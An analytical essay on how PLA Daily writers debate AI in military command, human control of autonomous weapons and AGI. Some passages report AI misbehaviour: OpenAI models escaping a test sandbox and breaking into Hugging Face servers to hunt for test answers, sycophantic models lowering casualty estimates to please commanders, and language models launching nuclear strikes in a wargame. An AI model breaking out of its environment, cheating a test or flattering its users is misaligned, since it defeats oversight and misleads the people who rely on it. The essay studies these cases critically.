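Koichiro Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, had already tried a slower method that avoids some of these problems. In the study published by NDU Press, Takagi examined all of the roughly 370 military theory articles that PLA Daily published in 2023 and asked whether the PLA overestimates AI. Besides the 40 articles on decision-making, he counted 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on cognitive operations and ten on situational awareness. He chose the year because Xi had mentioned intelligentization three times at the Party Congress in October 2022. (Takagi is wrong that the 2017 congress had not mentioned it.)

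Many of the articles discussed AI's limits. Machine learning often needs labelled examples, but intercepted signals and reconnaissance pictures arrive without labels, and an enemy deliberately mixes in false ones. A language model such as ChatGPT predicts the next word from its training text, so its answers on military subjects missing from that text are little better than random. Other authors worried that biased data could cause malfunctions, that unmanned weapons could start a war by accident, or that fighting could escalate faster than political leaders can decide. Some concluded that a person should stay in the loop, partly because AI has no ethics or empathy and does not understand the laws of war.

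The same year's articles included the forecast in which AI eventually dominates battlefield decisions. In the first phase, a commander asks a language model which past wars resemble the one he faces. In the second, he gives the model his guidance and it writes a plan for reconnaissance, firing or a whole operation. In the third, AI runs the process from planning through combat. Takagi reports no date for this, but he does report a possible obstacle. Some authors thought that AI would have to relearn within minutes or even seconds to keep up with a battle, and that only quantum computers could do this.

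Some of the reassurances were also conditional. Takagi summarises one argument that AI can approach human intelligence but not surpass it "until the technological singularity arrives", so people will remain in charge of the battlefield for the foreseeable future. He then restates this as the view that people will "always" be the decisive factor in war, although the first version allows for a time when they are no longer in charge. A keyword search could count both claims as affirmations, and Takagi's summary treats them as equivalent even though he read the articles.

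Takagi concludes that the PLA is "deeply aware" of AI's dangers and limits, and also knows that its reforms may rest on an overestimate. He says it bets on AI anyway because it hopes to design a new form of war in which the old difficulties no longer matter. He found one argument that compares those difficulties to horse manure in early twentieth-century London, where 300,000 horses made the problem seem insoluble until cars replaced them. The comparison leaves out the enemy, who will work hard to keep feeding false data to an army's machines.

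Takagi's historical examples support opposite conclusions. The Italian theorist Giulio Douhet expected bombers to win wars alone by terrorising civilians, and the Second World War proved him wrong. But German officers worked out in the 1920s how to use tanks that were still primitive, and in 1940 they beat a French army that had more and better ones. Takagi doesn't decide which case the PLA resembles. He also attributes the views of separate authors to the whole institution with the phrase "deeply aware". The officer who listed the dangers of biased data may not be the one who predicted that AI would dominate decisions, and they may not have convinced each other.

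### The article of 31 December 2024

On New Year's Eve 2024, PLA Daily published an article arguing that AI cannot replace human decision-making on the battlefield. The South China Morning Post reported on it in English, and The Star carried that story. The article gives several reasons, and advances in AI would weaken some much more than others.

Its first reason is that AI lacks self-awareness. Human commanders can reflect on what they have done and refine a plan as circumstances change, and the article denies that a machine can. This combines a claim about consciousness with a claim about performance. A program could compare predicted and actual casualties and change its plan without being aware of anything. If such programs revise plans well, their lack of self-awareness gives a commander little reason to overrule them.

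The article's second reason is creativity. It describes AI as confined within "predefined algorithmic boundaries" and often unoriginal in its responses, while a commander can adapt and exploit an enemy's weaknesses. PLA Daily had printed the opposite view the year before. Takagi found authors who expected AI to discover weaknesses that people might overlook and to use tactics that defy common sense. AlphaGo had already cast doubt on the claim that AI lacks originality, at least in games with fixed rules.

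The third is accountability, because a machine can't take responsibility for its decisions, however good they are. The article adds that AI is a "black box" whose users cannot see how it reached a result, so a human should make the final decision to guard against its errors. That safeguard works only if the commander has some other way to notice a mistake. If he has only the machine's conclusion and a minute to approve it, he will catch only the absurd errors.

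The article also recommends a division of labour in which "humans plan and AI executes". Elsewhere it describes machines that analyse data and suggest actions while commanders make the final decisions. Taken alone, the slogan would permit a good deal of autonomy at the tactical level, since drones executing an officer's plan might pick their own targets without further approval. If AI only suggests actions, the officer approves each attack.

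But the December article is restrictive on missile defence, saying that even autonomous systems typically rely on human operators for final decisions, to ensure accountability. Yuan and his co-authors would hand most of those decisions to machines. The article describes typical practice rather than setting a rule, and "final decision" could mean no more than switching the system to automatic. Still, the article addresses the tactical level, which most general affirmations of human authority do not.

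In the Post's summary, the article gives no date or level of AI ability at which its conclusion would change. It says AI should remain a tool "as AI evolves", so it is arguing against machine command, not predicting it. The Post repeatedly attributes the argument to China's military or the PLA, but an ordinary article in PLA Daily is not enough evidence for that. Three weeks after the December article, PLA Daily returned to the subject with the article on artificial general intelligence.

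### Why responsibility needs a person

The argument from accountability recurs throughout Lim's material. He cites a 2025 article whose author argues that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war, so AI cannot settle who should hold authority to command. In its 2025 submission to the UN on military AI, China similarly described humans as always the final bearers of responsibility (最终责任主体) and called for human control of "relevant weapon systems". The spokesman Jiang Bin and the foreign ministry's Sun Xiaobo were therefore using established language in 2026.

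The argument is roughly that decisions in war kill people and can ruin a country, so somebody must answer for them. To answer for a decision, one must be able to recognise it as one's own and accept blame or punishment. A program can do neither, so the decision must belong to a person.

The last step is the weakest, because people are often responsible for things they did not decide in detail. An officer who lays a minefield is responsible for where he puts it, although nobody approves each explosion. Likewise, an officer could be responsible for an air-defence battery that fires automatically, since she wrote its rules and switched it on. The argument therefore requires a person who is responsible for the system's actions but not one who approves each of them, so an army could accept it completely and still let machines make most decisions in battle.

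Someone who wants tighter control could reasonably reply that blaming an officer is pointless and unfair if she could not have foreseen what the machine would do. But that is an objection to unpredictable machines, whether or not they are fast. The officer whose battery follows a few fixed rules is not in the loop. Her colleague is, because he approves every strike from software he can't inspect, with ninety seconds for each. Yet she may be better able to answer for the result, because she understood what she was authorising.

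Lim found that PLA writers rarely defend human command on the political ground that commanders, unlike machines, carry the Party's authority, even though the PLA is the Party's army. Articles that defend it in operational terms, such as the battlefield and the chain of command, outnumber those that invoke Party control by well over twenty to one. He warns that this ratio measures language and not purpose, because a professional argument in the PLA can also serve political ends.

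Lim notes that officers who defend the commander's role are also defending their own standing against algorithms or political interference. They stand to gain from predicting that commanders will remain indispensable, much as Norinco's executives stood to gain from predicting a battlefield without people. This doesn't make the argument about responsibility wrong, but it is a reason not to treat its popularity among officers as independent support.

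The assurance was still appearing on 3 December 2026, when People's Daily's website reposted a PLA Daily article on how commanders' competence can meet the challenge of algorithms. The article proposes to "reaffirm and strengthen" the irreplaceable role of human wisdom in decisions about war. According to the article, algorithms calculate fast, recognise patterns and process masses of information, while people understand complicated situations, grasp the nature of war, make value judgements and bear ultimate responsibility. Better software might eventually match the first two human strengths. Responsibility is harder to transfer because it depends on who can be called to account. Value judgements may be too, if the question is whose values should count.

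### When the machine gives bad advice

PLA Daily has also paid more attention to the quality of the information AI gives commanders. Lim counted about 340 articles that link AI to training data, data quality, sampling or data governance, including nine in 2018, 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. Their rate rose from 0.9 per 100 AI articles in 2018 to 3.1 in 2025, a much steeper rise than that of affirmations of human authority. Some of these articles are probably about routine engineering, but others warn of specific failures, such as a model that directs fire at secondary targets because its training data was skewed, or systems that score well in tests but perform badly in practice because their training data was too narrow.

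These concerns aren't necessarily an argument for the human commander. An engineer can respond to skewed data by collecting better data, without reducing the machine's authority. Lim also found no article connecting bad data with officers who might misreport out of fear of Xi's purges, an omission he considers important.

A PLA Daily article reposted on 5 November 2026 accepts that AI has made the battlefield much more transparent by helping armies see more widely, calculate faster and act more precisely. But it argues that uncertainty remains, and is now harder to see and embedded in every link of the chain of command. For example, a radar might identify a vehicle as a missile launcher with 80 per cent confidence, while the commander's map shows only a red symbol marked "launcher". The commander has more information than his predecessors did, but the map omits the one-in-five chance that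 the symbol is wrong.

Another 2026 article, reported by the South China Morning Post, warned of AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is plainly false. Its author called this a "severe threat" to the quality of command decisions and to human-machine cooperation. If a commander already prefers a flank attack and asks the software to assess it, a sycophantic system may lower its casualty estimate to match his preference. He then makes the final decision, as the December 2024 article recommends, but relies on an estimate that reinforces his mistake.

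Keeping a person in charge does not solve this problem, and in a sense creates it, because a machine acting alone would have no commander to tailor its answers to. But removing the commander would leave nobody to check the machine's other errors. The commander could instead ask it to assess several plans without revealing which he prefers, or have a second officer ask.

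## Two National Defense University authors on artificial general intelligence

In "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI", published in PLA Daily on 21 January 2025, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, both of the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations, ask how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would change war and whether people could control it. AGI, which nobody had yet built, means AI that can match people across the whole range of mental work. Most PLA Daily authors discuss software with a narrower job, such as sorting reports or drafting plans.

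Hu held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. Xi Jinping signed the order awarding him a merit citation, and by 2020 his audio course on the science of war had more than 33 million plays on the PLA's education platform. The article's English translator concludes that when Hu writes about AGI, "it is not futurism". Hu's career is a good reason to take the article seriously, especially on simulation, but it gives him no special knowledge of when AGI will arrive, and the article represents only its authors' views.

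The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), can also mean "general-purpose AI", which is ordinary software with many uses, so a plan to spread it through industry may have nothing to do with human-level machines. In October 2025 Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, argued that AGI had "quietly become central" to Beijing's strategy. The translator objects that much of Johnson's evidence fits "general-purpose AI" better. Rong and Hu use the English letters "AGI" almost throughout, which the translator takes as a sign that they mean human-level AI. Their worry that AGI could become too intelligent to supervise supports this reading.

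The two authors use the term AGI inconsistently. They first describe large language models as forerunners of AGI and later call them "a representative form" of it. Some of their claims about AGI, such as its use in deepfakes, therefore concern software that armies can already get.

### Better weapons and new reasons for war

The article's five headings are all questions, and the first is whether AGI is merely an "enabling" technology (赋能, *funeng*), meaning one that improves what an army already has. Rong and Hu think it is more than that, because it would exceed people in reaction speed and knowledge and, above all, speed up science. It might, for example, design a replacement for the tank instead of just improving its gunsight. They write that "many" people expect large models only to make existing weapons smarter, and to disappoint as cyberweapons did.

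Rong and Hu's firmest forecast about combat is that AGI will give autonomous weapons advanced intelligence, and that speed and numbers will make those weapons strong in attack and hard to stop. The forecast depends on AGI arriving and has no date. It covers what the weapons will be able to do, but not whether an officer will approve their attacks. The supporting evidence is thin. Rong and Hu say "enabling" is too weak a word for what AI already does in intelligence analysis, training and logistics, but software that speeds up ammunition delivery is a fairly good example of an enabling technology.

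Rong and Hu next ask whether AGI will end war. The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars begin when governments misjudge each other's strength or will. If two governments each give themselves a 70 per cent chance of winning, at least one is wrong, and an accurate forecast might persuade it to settle. Some scholars therefore expect AGI to make war rarer. Rong and Hu accept that it could prevent many misjudgements, but reply that some wars have other causes and that no forecast removes all uncertainty. AGI is hard to predict or understand, and nobody has experience using it, so it would add an "artificial intelligence fog" of its own. Good forecasts might also make leaders overconfident and tempt them to gamble.

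The article adds that AGI could make it safer to attack than to wait. Suppose two countries have 100 missile launchers each, and a surprise drone attack can destroy 80 of the other side's. Whoever attacks first has 100 launchers against 20, so both have a reason to attack early even if neither wants a war. If good defences kept the loss to ten, a country would lose little by waiting. The argument therefore holds only if AGI helps attackers more than defenders, which the article asserts but does not show. Yuan Yun and his co-authors wanted to give machines command authority in air, missile and network defence, so fast machines might help the defender just as much. It is also unclear whether the view is Rong and Hu's own, because the passage begins with what "some scholars argue".

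The two authors expect AGI to be easier to obtain than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. They think it very likely that immature versions will reach the battlefield because some countries lag behind others. As a precedent, they cite the small and medium-sized countries that began buying drones in large numbers after seeing what drones did in recent wars.

### The deterrence dilemma

A deterrent works by convincing an enemy that an attack would do it more harm than good. Rong and Hu call a deterrent "ultimate" when it is too powerful to use, as nuclear weapons are when each side can destroy the other. They ask whether AGI could become one, which leads them to ask whether people can give it the authority to fire. They don't choose between withholding that authority, which would make the deterrent much weaker, and granting it, which would leave human life and death to a machine that has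 no relation to either.

They don't explain why withholding authority would weaken deterrence, but the reason is presumably speed. Suppose an officer needs ten minutes to confirm an attack and order a counterattack, and the enemy's drones need four minutes to destroy every launcher they can find.

| | An officer must approve the counterattack | The machine may fire by itself |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy can find every launcher | No counterattack, so the enemy has little to fear | An immediate counterattack, but a false alarm could start a war |
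| Half the launchers are well hidden | A counterattack with half the launchers after ten minutes | An immediate counterattack, but a false alarm could start a war |

The dilemma is severe only if the launchers are easy to find. A government that can hide half of them can keep the officer in charge and still make a serious threat. AGI might become very good at finding hidden launchers, which would make the dilemma severe again, but Rong and Hu don't argue this.

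They also leave out the middle position, on the loop, where Chen Hanghui had put commanders. They contrast only people in the loop, with full oversight, and people out of the loop, with the machine fully autonomous. An officer can do little in four minutes, but she could decide beforehand that the machine may fire at ships that have already fired but never at a city. This would keep much of the deterrent and limit the damage from a false alarm, though only if she foresaw the situation.

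To show the danger of handing over authority, the article cites a wargame in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, even from a neutral posture. It credits the study to Cornell University, but Cornell only hosts the website where the paper appeared. The researchers worked at Stanford, Georgia Tech, Northeastern and the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme. All five models they tested tended to escalate, and some used nuclear weapons. These results are a good reason not to give those models the authority to launch nuclear weapons, but they are weaker evidence about a weapon built to follow strict rules. A wargame's result can also depend heavily on its set-up, which the article doesn't discuss.

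Deterrence depends on what an enemy believes about who may fire. By Rong and Hu's reasoning, a foreign government that believed China's promises of human control would fear Chinese weapons less. China's 2022 working paper partly resolves the conflict between these promises and deterrence, because it counts a weapon as under human control if people can suspend it. A machine that fires at once but obeys a recall order could therefore meet that standard and still deter an attack.

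### Control over a more capable machine

Rong and Hu attribute doubts about controlling AGI to other people. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said he had never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one, and add that some research teams think people may be unable to supervise a superintelligent AI. They ask whether "we" can truly control a powerful AGI, and say only that the question deserves deep reflection.

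People could also approve every shot in a war and still have very little control over it. Rong and Hu cite the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, who says that computers need not send killer robots because they can get people to pull the trigger. Rong and Hu themselves warn that AGI could win people's trust through language and falsify what they see of a battlefield, which would let a malicious actor manipulate their will to fight.

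Their conclusion is nonetheless firm: AI must remain under human control. They give three reasons.

- War depends on "human nature" (人性), by which they mean something that culture, history, behaviour and values determine, and AI can hardly reproduce it.
- People train AI, so it will never be free of bias and needs their oversight.
- Somebody might misuse it in a moment of passion or impulse.

The translator finds the last reason strange, because human passion seems a poor argument for human control. The reason makes more sense if "control" means rules and a chain of command that stop any one angry person from using a weapon.

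None of these reasons addresses Hinton's point. If people can't control a more intelligent machine, saying that they must won't help, and the natural conclusion would be not to build it. Rong and Hu instead want readers to "boldly embrace" AGI while staying cautious, to study it and strengthen oversight, and above all to learn how to work with it and guard against an enemy using it in a surprise attack. An army that fears such an attack will want its own AGI quickly, which leaves less time to find out whether anyone can control it.

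Elsewhere they are surprisingly sure of AGI's limits. They answer the question of whether AGI could overturn the theory of war by saying that war is also a practical activity, and that AGI is fundamentally incapable of grasping its practical side. That claim is hard to reconcile with a machine that equals people, let alone one that surpasses them.

### Who says that people will leave the battlefield

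In the section on whether AGI will change the nature of war, Rong and Hu report a prediction that AI warfare will far exceed human capability and push people off the battlefield entirely. They introduce it with "some say", then ask whether a fight between machines would still be violent and bloody warfare, whether simulations could settle a war before it began, and whether "unmanned" warfare is warfare at all. Foreign analysts are more likely to notice the prediction than any other sentence, but quoting it without "some say" would misrepresent a reported view as a forecast by the designer of the PLA's wargames.

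They don't reject the view either. They argue that the essence of war, whatever its form, is still to make an enemy submit, but that is a separate question. People who have left the battlefield could still command from the rear, as many PLA authors expect.

| Subject | What Rong and Hu assert | What they report from others | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | AGI will make autonomous weapons far more capable | Large models only improve existing weapons | Nothing |
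| Causes of war | AGI can't remove all uncertainty | War will become rarer or disappear | Nothing |
| Authority to fire | Withholding it weakens deterrence | Language models launched nuclear attacks in a wargame | Whether a machine should have it |
| Control | AI must remain under human control | People may be unable to supervise a superintelligent AI | Whether people can control AGI |
| People on the battlefield | War's essence will not change | AI will push people off it entirely | Whether war between machines is still war |

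Excluding headings, the translated text contains 17 questions, all in the sections on deterrence, the nature of war and the theory of war. The authors are confident that AGI will make autonomous weapons more capable, but they are much less sure who will be in charge of them, and they do not forecast machine command at any level. In an afterword, the column's editor, Ye Chaoyang, writes that people who believe they have come 90 per cent of the way to AGI look back and find they may have barely passed 10 per cent.

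### Whether PLA writers followed it up

The translator, writing in 2026, found no follow-up to the article's discussion of AGI as a force that people might be unable to control. PLA writers had turned to practical matters, such as procurement and the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Several later texts fit that description. In June 2026 Sputnik Arabic relayed more of the South China Morning Post's report on AI sycophancy in command. The PLA's recommendations included systems that show their assumptions, the evidence against them and alternative scenarios, and using different models to check each other's work. These are sensible precautions against machine error, but they would help little if people could no longer supervise the machine.

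On 17 November a PLA Daily headline about intelligent technology and military theory used "enabling", a word Rong and Hu reject. This doesn't necessarily mean the article's author thinks little of AI, since the opening lines credit the technology with reshaping the inner workings of war. A week later Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026) wrote about how intelligentized warfare changes commanders' thinking, in the same Military Forum section where Rong and Hu's article had appeared. They propose that people judge quality and machines measure quantity. They also expect databases of past wars and exercises to turn the art of command from a flash of genius into something an army can accumulate and improve. That conflicts with Rong and Hu's claim that AGI can't grasp the practical side of war, but Zhang and Meng are writing about an aid to commanders, so their article is not really a follow-up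 to Rong and Hu's.

The fear of losing control returned, mostly in texts about international politics. In March 2026 the defence ministry's spokesman Jiang Bin criticised American military AI and warned that the dystopia of the film *The Terminator* could one day become real, according to *Çin Savunma Bakanlığı uyardı!* in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit. In September, before the Xiangshan Forum, Xie Siqiang (2026) of the Academy of Military Sciences argued in PLA Daily for international rules and warned that autonomous systems might escalate a conflict if they went out of control. His warning doesn't require AGI, because a fairly simple drone can also go out of control.

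The fullest discussion came from the Party journal *Seeking Truth* rather than the PLA. In July its website published a commentary by Zhong Yan (2026) on an incident at the American company OpenAI. During a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to look for material about the test. Zhong compared them to a candidate who leaves the exam room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. He cited Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that people will lose control of AI completely, and the French researcher Yann LeCun's view that such fears project human behaviour onto machines.

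Zhong argued that a capable system can combine hundreds of small steps into a path its designers never imagined. This is also a problem for military command, because an officer could approve every step without seeing where they lead. But Zhong was writing about civilian AI. He wanted better safeguards and clear limits on what AI agents may decide, not an end to their development.

Someone in the PLA may have taken up Rong and Hu's questions outside these texts. PLA Daily publishes so much about AI that a reply could easily go unnoticed, and officers may have answered in secret. Neither Jiang nor Xie mentions the deterrence dilemma, which would have been awkward in a public call for restraint because it implies that keeping people in control is a military disadvantage.

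## PLA Daily articles of 2026 on people moving out of the loop

Rong and Hu did not settle whether a machine should have the authority to fire. *Grasping the Features of Combat Systems' Intelligentized Evolution*, published in PLA Daily on 12 November 2026, describes how machines might come to have it. Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng (2026) write that people are moving from approving each step in the loop to supervising on the loop, and that in the end they "may" move out of it. They also want people to review machine decisions and keep final control. The article is useful mainly for the mechanism it describes, in which officers write rules in advance and machines apply them.

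### From giving orders to writing rules

PLA Daily gives three reasons for armies to change. Algorithms now come close to human performance, or exceed it, in recognising images, planning routes and drafting plans. Rival armies are investing heavily, and none wants to fall visibly behind. Processing data by hand also slows down everything else, so putting AI into Boyd's loop speeds up decisions. Drone swarms make the change more urgent because they are unpredictable, and an army that relies on plans made beforehand struggles against them. The argument is close to the one Chen Hanghui made in 2016, with more about competition, and it contains no figures for how fast combat is or will become.

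Three shifts follow, the first from preset to evolving capability. Armies used to fight a whole war with roughly the abilities they had at its start. The authors expect a combat system to collect data as it fights, update its algorithms, test them in simulation and keep improving, "offline" in peacetime and "online" in war. A long war would then favour whichever side learned faster. Suppose both sides start with drones that miss half their targets, and one side cuts its misses by a tenth each week while the other cuts them by a twentieth. After ten weeks the first misses 17 per cent and the second 30 per cent. The advantage might not last, though, because an enemy who changes his camouflage can make much of what the drones have learned useless.

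The second shift is from central control to rules. In a traditional command structure, reports go up level by level and orders come back down the same way, which the article considers too slow. It proposes making the design of rules the main work of command: common rules of engagement, limits on what each unit may do, and a logic for cooperation. The rules would give decision power to a huge number of "micro-decision centres" (微决策中心), which sense, judge, decide and act by themselves. The article predicts that well-coordinated action will emerge from this, and that the force will be harder to disable because it no longer depends on a few headquarters.

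Suppose forty drones are hunting artillery. Under central control, a drone that spots a gun sends a picture to headquarters, where an officer confirms the target and assigns an attacker. Under the proposed scheme, officers write the rules before launch. The drones may attack tracked artillery inside a ten-by-ten-kilometre area, must leave alone anything within 500 metres of a village, and may send no more than two drones against one gun. The drone that finds the gun checks the rules, tells the others that it is attacking, and attacks. Officers chose the kind of target and the area, but nobody at headquarters decided to attack that particular gun.

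A narrower version of this idea appeared in PLA Daily in April 2023, in an article on teaming drones with crewed aircraft and vehicles. Its author wanted the crewed platform to set a drone's task, including the starting and end conditions and any constraints along the way. The drone would keep formation and avoid threats by itself. The author added that drones at the time were not very autonomous. Sheng, Liang and Song extend preset rules from a drone that assists a crew to the whole combat system.

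Chinese authors also describe this kind of delegation in foreign armies. In *AI Reshapes Modern Warfare's Command Support Systems* (PLA Daily, 12 October), Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu (2026) of the National Defense University write that AI makes it possible to put standard combat rules into weapons beforehand. They claim that Russian commanders need only mark out an airspace and set limits for groups of Geran-2 and Lancet drones, which then search for targets and attack by themselves. They cite no source for this claim, so it is better evidence of what two teachers of officers think possible than of how Russia's drones work.

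The same article describes a Ukrainian system, Marichka, that calculates the balance of forces and likely losses and offers a brigade several plans. The commander still decides on the objective, timing and forces. Li and Ji conclude that AI should take over repetitive support work so that commanders can concentrate on strategic judgement and "key" combat decisions. They don't explain which decisions are key, but these apparently don't include choosing individual targets for the drones they describe.

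The third shift that Sheng and the two co-authors describe is from human control to a partnership with machines. Machines watch the battlefield, process data and do dangerous work such as breaking through enemy defences. People keep strategic judgement, risk control and ethical choices, and go from being operators to being "rule designers and final arbiters" (规则设计者和最终裁决者). The authors add that more intelligent systems will place higher demands on people's understanding, ethics and ability to handle emergencies.

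The authors state without qualification that people will move onto the loop, but say only that they "may" move out of it. They therefore expect people to stop approving each action, and only raise the possibility that people will stop supervising too. They don't sort decisions into tactical, campaign and strategic. The forecast probably concerns tactics, since people keep strategic judgement and the micro-decision centres are individual combat units, but the authors don't say who would make campaign-level decisions. Yuan Yun and his co-authors were more cautious, since they gave only defensive examples, whereas these authors include breaking through enemy defences, which is an attack.

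### Three stages without dates

In the first of the article's three stages, an army adds AI to its existing structure. The software makes particular jobs more efficient, and using it produces data, tests the technology and builds officers' trust in the machines. Eventually the old structure limits the gains. If software finds a target in ten seconds but the order to attack takes twenty minutes to pass through three headquarters, faster software will hardly help.

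The second stage begins when the use of AI passes a "critical point". The army reorganises, with fewer layers of command, mixed units from several services and partial autonomy. In the third stage, the combat system senses, decides, cooperates and evolves by itself. Each stage solves a problem that the one before created, as in Marxist dialectics, so the sequence seems inevitable. But an army could stop at the second stage if it judged further autonomy too dangerous.

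The authors give no dates, and they don't say how to measure the critical point or whether the PLA has reached it. Hu and Sun's 2021 sequence had rough dates, but Wu Mingxi's vision of unmanned war is also undated. The Taiwanese analyst Chieh Chung says in UDN's *軍事AI實戰／共軍無人戰力 有產業規模優勢* that PLA drones can currently perform only a single task assigned by their own unit and can't fight as a real swarm. If he is right, the PLA is still some way from having many micro-decision centres.

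The stages are also hard to reconcile with the third shift. The authors write that more autonomy makes it more necessary for people to constrain the machines with rules and to "supervise and intervene" (监督干预), the same words they had used for people on the loop. They also deny that the last stage is simply "unmanned". People are therefore still on the loop when the combat system reaches full autonomy, and it is unclear when they would leave it.

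The two passages make most sense if they apply to different decisions. A drone could choose one gun over another with nobody in or on the loop, while an officer supervises the whole swarm and can order it home. The article doesn't make this distinction, but without it the promise of human supervision would contradict the prediction that supervision will end. Quoting only the sentence about people out of the loop leaves out the promise, while a keyword search like Lim's would probably count the article as affirming human authority and miss the prediction.

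### Safeguards that depend on the machine

Sheng and the two co-authors address the danger that nobody can see how an AI system reached its decision. They propose testing the system throughout its life, including a stability test that it must pass before use. They also want engineers to be able to trace how it produced a result, and commanders to place human review points in the chain of decisions. When the system's confidence is low, it should automatically hand the case back to a person.

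They also worry that one failed unit could mislead others until the whole system collapses. They propose spreading functions across a network and using an AI monitor to find and isolate faulty parts. A third danger is an arms race in highly autonomous offensive weapons, which might make wars easier to start or lead one side to misjudge the other. To address this, they call for international rules and for making people's final control explicit.

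The stability test conflicts with the first of the three shifts. If a drone's software passes on Monday and then learns from four days of fighting, the version that attacks on Friday has not been tested. The army can either repeat the test after every update, which slows the learning that is supposed to win a long war, or trust that the changes are harmless. A self-evolving system also comes close to meeting the evolution condition in China's 2022 working paper, although a swarm that officers could recall would still fall outside the proposed ban.

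A machine can hand back doubtful cases only if it can detect its own uncertainty. PLA Daily's article on hidden uncertainty, published a week earlier on 5 November, gives good reason to doubt that it can. If every link in the chain of command contains uncertainty that is hard to see, the last link may be far too confident.

In a hypothetical chain of three links, a sensor reports that a vehicle is real rather than a decoy, one program identifies it as artillery, and another classifies it as the enemy's. Each is right nine times in ten but passes on only its answer. The last program treats the first two answers as certain, so it reports 90 per cent confidence. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. If the commander has ordered the system to hand every case below 80 per cent to a person, it should hand over this one, but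 it attacks instead.

Engineers can reduce the problem by making each program report its uncertainty along with its answer. That won't help with errors that the programs share. An enemy who paints his trucks to look like artillery, or plants false data before the war, can make all the programs give wrong answers with high confidence.

### Whether the final arbiter has time

Human review is even harder to combine with speed. If each of the forty drones decides once a minute whether to attack something it has seen, the swarm makes 200 decisions in five minutes. An officer who needs thirty seconds to examine a picture can review only ten of them in that time, so she can't approve every attack without delaying the swarm. Confidence thresholds would let her concentrate on the doubtful cases, but they would help less if there were many of them.

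| Share that the machine hands back | Cases in five minutes | Time the officer needs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 10 | 5 minutes |
| 20 per cent | 40 | 20 minutes |
| 50 per cent | 100 | 50 minutes |

If the machine refers 5 per cent of cases to her, she just keeps up. Even then, if it is wrong in one of every twenty cases it doesn't refer, nine or ten mistakes will never reach her. An enemy can also increase the share of cases she must review by scattering decoys, which are often cheaper than guns. The November article doesn't say what a drone should do while its case waits. If it holds fire, the enemy can paralyse the swarm by confusing it. If it attacks when nobody answers in time, the review is optional in practice.

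Air-defence officers face much the same problem. In an interview with Chou Yu-ping, a former planning chief of Taiwan's air-defence command, a reporter for UDN suggested that, as attack drones become fully autonomous, the human decision has changed from confirming an engagement to calling it off at the last moment. Chou advised officers to question the machine's answer before accepting it. He also warned that AI identifies a target only with some probability, and that in a mass attack the moral burden falls on whoever presses the button. His advice helps only if the officer has time to follow it, since she would otherwise be responsible for an identification she could not check.

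She may also have reasons not to object. The Indian general Vipul Singhal, quoted in The New Indian Express' *Officials should become technocrats to counter emerging threats*, described a commander whose software recommends a strike within seconds. His superiors may question him if he refuses and the target escapes, but he has no "moral buffer" if he accepts and the software was wrong. An army that punishes missed chances more reliably than mistaken attacks will teach its officers to accept the software's recommendations, even when they have the time and authority to reject them.

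So people can't be final arbiters in the sense of being the last to examine each decision. An officer who reviews an attack after the machine has carried it out can correct the rules for the next one, but she can't undo the damage.

### Authority exercised beforehand

A defender of the November article can reply that "final" means highest in authority, not necessarily last in time. A supreme court is the final judge of a country's laws although it hears very few cases. Similarly, officers exercise their authority when they write the rules, decide whether to launch and set the conditions for stopping. On this view, it is acceptable for machines to act faster than people can review their actions, because people have already made the decisions that matter. This reading fits the article well, which calls for moving the main work of command into rule design.

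The reply is strongest for limits that don't require the machine to judge anything. If each of the forty drones carries one warhead and can fly only inside the box and only for twenty minutes, the worst result is forty explosions within a hundred square kilometres. This is true no matter how fast the drones decide or how badly they identify targets, as long as the enemy can't deceive their navigation. An officer who accepts that worst case has made a real decision.

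Limits on the kind of target are weaker. "Attack only tracked artillery" means, in practice, "attack whatever the software classifies as tracked artillery". If the software evolves during the war, the same rule can permit different attacks without any officer rewriting it. The rule designer therefore has to control software updates as well as the text of the rules, which the article doesn't discuss.

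Officers can also build pauses into the rules. The swarm might have to stop after ten attacks until an officer renews its permission, which would slow it somewhat but give her a chance to notice that something has gone wrong. Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao (2026) lend support to this in *Precise Command Viewed Dialectically*, published in PLA Daily on 21 June. They accept that AI speeds up war, but write that speed must serve the purpose of the whole operation and that commanders should shape the tempo, sometimes fast and sometimes slow. A quick attack gains little if the infantry isn't ready to follow it. Pauses are much harder to use in missile defence, where the enemy largely sets the tempo.

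Zhu Yelei and Cai also complicate the choice between central control and rules. They want a senior commander to use new technology to control important units precisely, but they warn him against getting lost in local details and suppressing the initiative of subordinates. They say that how closely he directs subordinates should depend on the task, the surroundings and the subordinates' ability. They are writing about officers and units, to whom a commander can explain his intention. A machine that has only rules may follow them exactly even when an officer would see that they no longer made sense.

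That is the main weakness of exercising authority beforehand, and better rules only partly fix it. A rule about civilians would protect refugees sheltering beside a tracked gun only if the drones could recognise people under a tarpaulin.

Writing good rules requires officers who know what tends to go wrong in battle, and the PLA has few of them at the top. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, whom Lim describes as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Lower-ranking officers may also get less practice if machines make the small decisions they used to learn from. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study of command and control for the British Foreign Office, warns that heavy reliance on automated tools can weaken professional judgement. It recommends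 that staff stay able to challenge machine outputs and to work when systems fail. The November authors expect people to need more of these abilities as machines take over, but don't explain where people would acquire them.

Li and Ji also write that when algorithms judge the results of attacks, their speed magnifies the harm done by a mistake. If the software wrongly reports that a bridge is still standing, a fast system may attack it again before anybody looks at a photograph. They want human review and a traceable chain of responsibility to develop along with the software. Investigators can trace responsibility afterwards, however fast the system is, but human review has to happen before the second attack to prevent it.

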